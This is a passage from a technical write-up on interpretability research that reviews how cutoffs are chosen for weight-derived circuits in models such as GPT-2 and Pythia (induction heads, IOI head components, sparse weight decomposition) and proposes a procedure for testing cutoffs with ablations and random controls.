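GPT-2 medium is the cleanest replication. Its community is a smaller share of the model, and the controls do almost nothing. Pythia-160m is reasonably good too. In GPT-Neo, random heads destroy most of the gain, so the experiment has no power there, and Wang reports it as a caveat instead of as evidence. In GPT-2 large, the ablation adds 4.8 nats to the loss on ordinary text and raises the loss even on the first, unpredictable block, so some of the effect must be general damage. (The figure exceeds 100% because the model now does worse on the second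 block than on the first.)

In Pythia-2.8B, the layer-matched controls destroy 90.5% of the gain, but they overlap heavily with the community. The community has more than half the heads in 17 layers, so 222 of the 443 heads in those controls had to come from the community. The size-matched controls each removed 443 of the 581 heads outside the community, about three-quarters of them, and the median loss of gain was 2.9%. This is close to a sufficiency test, since the community can do nearly all of the copying with the remaining quarter of the other heads and all the MLPs. The circuit is large, though, and not minimal.

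In the two larger GPT-2 models, removing the five strongest induction heads reduces the gain by less than 5%, even though these heads visibly perform induction. A circuit can therefore contain heads that the model uses and still fail a necessity test if the threshold is too strict to include their backups.

### Three cutoffs on neurons

Wang also varied a cutoff for neurons. He summed each neuron's squared composition scores with the five induction heads across all three channels, then removed the 100, 300 or 1,000 neurons with the highest totals.

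| Neurons removed | GPT-2 small | Random sets, median (highest) | Pythia-160m | Random sets, median (highest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.6% | 0.0% (0.2%) | 0.2% | 0.3% (1.5%) |
| 300 | 3.4% | 0.1% (2.0%) | 4.2% | 0.9% (17.9%) |
| 1,000 | 19.5% | 0.1% (0.9%) | 37.1% | 5.1% (9.2%) |

Whether the score appears to identify important neurons depends on the cutoff. At 100 neurons, it appears to identify none. At 1,000, which is 2.7% of the neurons, it does far better than chance in both models. The result for Pythia is less specific, because removing those 1,000 neurons also raises the loss on ordinary text by 1.42 nats, compared with 0.09 for random sets.

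The order within the ranking is less well supported. In GPT-2 small, removing the top 100 neurons lowers the gain by 0.006 percentage points per neuron, removing the next 200 lowers it by 0.014 per neuron, and removing the next 700 lowers it by 0.023 per neuron. If a higher score meant a more important neuron, and the effects simply added up, these numbers would fall. They may rise because neurons compensate for one another, so removing them does little damage until many are gone, or because the score separates relevant neurons from irrelevant ones without ranking the relevant ones correctly. In either case, a strict cutoff would keep neurons whose removal alone has little effect.

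### Removing one part of a head

Merullo and colleagues intervened on much smaller units, the rank-one parts of a head's singular value decomposition. They measured the inhibition score, which is name mover 9.9's attention to the correct name minus its attention to the repeated one. It averages about 0.7 on IOI prompts. To delete a part, they set its singular value to zero and rebuilt the head's weights.

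Deleting the part with the highest composition score from an S-inhibition head generally lowers the inhibition score by 7–14%, though it has little effect for head 7.3. That drop is fairly large for one part out of 64, given that the other three S-inhibition heads are still working.

The reverse test keeps only one part in each S-inhibition head. Keeping the highest-scoring parts reduces the effect from 0.7 to about 0.3, while keeping the parts with the largest singular values reduces it to 0.04. In this test, alignment with the reader is therefore a much better guide than strength to which parts matter. The four highest-scoring parts, out of 256, keep about 43% of the effect, but more than half of it comes from parts that a top-one cutoff would discard. Because the test leaves the rest of the model intact, it shows sufficiency only within these four heads.

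To test whether these directions affect the model's answer as well as its attention, Merullo and colleagues copied the activity along them from one prompt into a minimally different one. This removed 97.5% of the model's preference between the two names, on average, and switched its answer in 35% of cases. A direction that earlier researchers had optimised for this purpose scored 111.5% and 45.1% on the same measures. The directions from the weights come fairly close to that without any training.

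The same parts matter outside IOI. In a task where the model must name the item missing from a list, Merullo and colleagues raised accuracy on three-item lists from 64% to 86% by setting the S-inhibition parts to values chosen according to the position of the right answer. Because the values depended on the right answer's position, this is evidence that the parts can control behaviour, but weaker evidence that the model normally uses them that way.

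### The strongest link into head 9.9

An edge can have a high score and still have little effect on behaviour. Part 8.3.0 has the strongest edge into the queries of head 9.9, ranking above every S-inhibition part, but deleting it hardly changes the inhibition score on IOI.

Merullo and colleagues suggest that 8.3.0 has another purpose, which is to point head 9.9 to words that would make sense as the next token. They first ruled out two simpler explanations. Head 8.3 isn't a name mover, because it scored 0% on a copying test where 9.9 scored 100%. It doesn't behave like an S-inhibition head either, since scaling its output doesn't switch 9.9 from one name to the other.

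This reply is reasonable, because a score computed without a task need not favour IOI. But the same reply could be made to any failed prediction, since there is always another task that nobody has tried. It becomes testable once someone names the task. Here the evidence is thin, because pushing the residual stream along the 8.3.0 direction had only a small and inconsistent effect on 9.9. Merullo and colleagues point out that this test may be unfair for phrases such as "the corridor", where 8.3 attends to the last word but 9.9 would need to copy the first. Deleting 8.3.0 on text where 8.3 is highly active would be a better test, since a large push along a direction can have effects that its normal use does not.

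### Sparse Weight Decomposition

*Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* runs both tests over a range of circuit sizes, which makes it a useful model for testing cutoffs. The method approximates a weight matrix $W$ by the product of two matrices $A$ and $B$ in which many entries are zero. For an input $h$,

$$hW \approx \sum_i z_i\,B_{i,:} \qquad z_i = h\,A_{:,i}$$

Each unit $i$ computes one number $z_i$ from a few coordinates of the input, using a column of $A$, and $z_i$ affects a few coordinates of the output through a row of $B$. Most of the experiments replace a single MLP matrix, such as the output matrix of layer 8 in GPT-2 small, which gives 768 units. An "edge" here is a non-zero entry of $A$ or $B$, so edge counts can't be compared with those in a graph of attention heads.

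The ranking uses the task. If $g$ is the average logit (the model's raw score for a token) of the right answers minus that of the wrong ones, the score of unit $i$ is

$$a_i = \mathbb{E}\left[\max\left(0,\; z_i\,\frac{\partial g}{\partial z_i}\right)\right]$$

averaged over training examples. The researchers rank the units once, then test the top $k$ on separate examples for many values of $k$. They keep those units and ablate the rest, or do the reverse, and report the smallest tested circuit that reaches each level of sufficiency or necessity.

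When the replacement matrices were equally accurate, sparse units reached the same levels with fewer edges than transcoder features on all four GPT-2 tasks, and single-matrix tests on Qwen models of up to 27 billion parameters showed the same trend. On the greater-than task, with ablated units set to zero, the sparse units needed 12,303 edges for full sufficiency, while transcoder features needed 184,320. That comparison isn't quite like for like, because it used a sparser and slightly less accurate replacement. The size of the difference also depends on whether one counts edges or units. A fully connected transcoder feature has 3,840 edges at this matrix and an average sparse unit has 768, so the circuits have roughly 48 and 16 units respectively. The fifteenfold reduction in edges therefore combines a factor of three from using fewer units and a factor of five from having fewer edges per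 unit.

The sufficiency figures also need care, because they divide the circuit's score by that of the unpruned model without subtracting $Q(\varnothing)$, and everything outside the replaced matrix keeps working. In one case, three units reached a sufficiency of 0.962 on a task about documentation strings. If the model could do the task almost as well with all of this matrix's units fixed at their averages, those three would have high sufficiency without contributing much. The necessity test helps detect this, because removing units from a matrix that hardly matters would cause only a small drop.

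There is a version that fits $A$ and $B$ without any data, but only the fitting is data-free.

| Step | Induction community | Parts of S-inhibition heads | Sparse Weight Decomposition, zero-data version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defining the units | Architecture | Weights | Weights |
| Scoring them | Weights | Weights | Gradients on task examples |
| Deciding what to test | Known induction heads | Known IOI heads | Task performance at each size |
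| Value after ablation | Average over prompts | Zero | Average over task examples |

The zero-data version also shows that judging circuits by their weights can be misleading. At 75% sparsity, its factors are closer to the original matrix than factors fitted to the model's activations (relative error 0.366 against 0.415). But at high sparsity, the model predicts better with the factors fitted to activations, because they are accurate on the inputs it actually receives.

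### How to test a cutoff

A proper test would treat the cutoff as the variable. For GPT-2 small, it could run as follows:

1. Fix the score, the preprocessing, the tasks and the ablation method before looking at any results.
2. Choose graph sizes evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, from about 30 edges to all 28,512.
3. At each size, keep only the selected edges and measure sufficiency, then remove only those edges and measure necessity.
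4. Repeat both measurements on random graphs of the same size, and on graphs that rank edges by activations.
5. Check the main result with a second ablation method.

The random graphs should have the same number of edges as the weight-derived graph in each channel and between each pair of layers. Ideally each head should also keep its number of edges. Otherwise the weight-derived graph could outperform them just because it includes hubs that matter for every behaviour. A p-value of 0.05 requires at least 19 random graphs at each size, and 0.01 requires at least 99.

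*Every Component Is a Lookup* (Chen, Plaat and van Stein, 2026) provides a good activation-based ranking. Its method, UNPACK, runs the model once, holds the attention weights and neuron activations at the values they took, and calculates how much each component contributes to later ones. In Pythia models from 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, its scores predicted the damage from cutting a component's outputs to later layers, with rank correlations between 0.72 and 0.96 within layers. On IOI prompts in GPT-2 small, it gave S-inhibition heads a median rank of 1 among the attention heads that feed the name movers' queries. A weight-derived ranking that puts 8.3.0 first has to be judged against UNPACK's ranking.

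UNPACK has a limitation too, because it gives layer-0 components high scores whether or not the prompt contains the task. The researchers found this by comparing IOI prompts with matched prompts that use three different names. Scores for the known IOI heads fell sharply on the matched prompts, while scores for layer 0 barely changed. The sweep should also include matched prompts, so that a graph is not credited for edges the model needs on all text.

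A graph of the whole model has to cover everything the model does, so a 285-edge graph could fail on IOI and still describe the model well. A fair test would either score the graph on ordinary text, as Turner and colleagues did with their one-layer model, or extract a task's subgraph by a rule fixed in advance, such as taking every kept path into the name movers.

To summarise the sweep in one number, one can average sufficiency over the logarithm of the edge count $E$:

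$$\frac{1}{\ln(E_{\max}/E_{\min})}\int_{E_{\min}}^{E_{\max}} \text{sufficiency}(E)\,\frac{dE}{E}$$

On an ordinary scale, half of the average would come from graphs with more than 14,256 edges, where the choice of edges matters least. The baseline to subtract is the same average for random graphs.

Researchers could use that number to compare scores, such as the composition score and the projection kernel, without picking a cutoff. The full curve would help them choose the cutoff itself. If sufficiency rises steeply and then levels off at about the same circuit size for several tasks, that size is a sensible place to cut. If it rises gradually, or levels off at a different size for each task, no single cutoff suits the model. A cutoff chosen from the curve would depend on data as well as weights, so it would need testing on tasks that weren't used to choose it.
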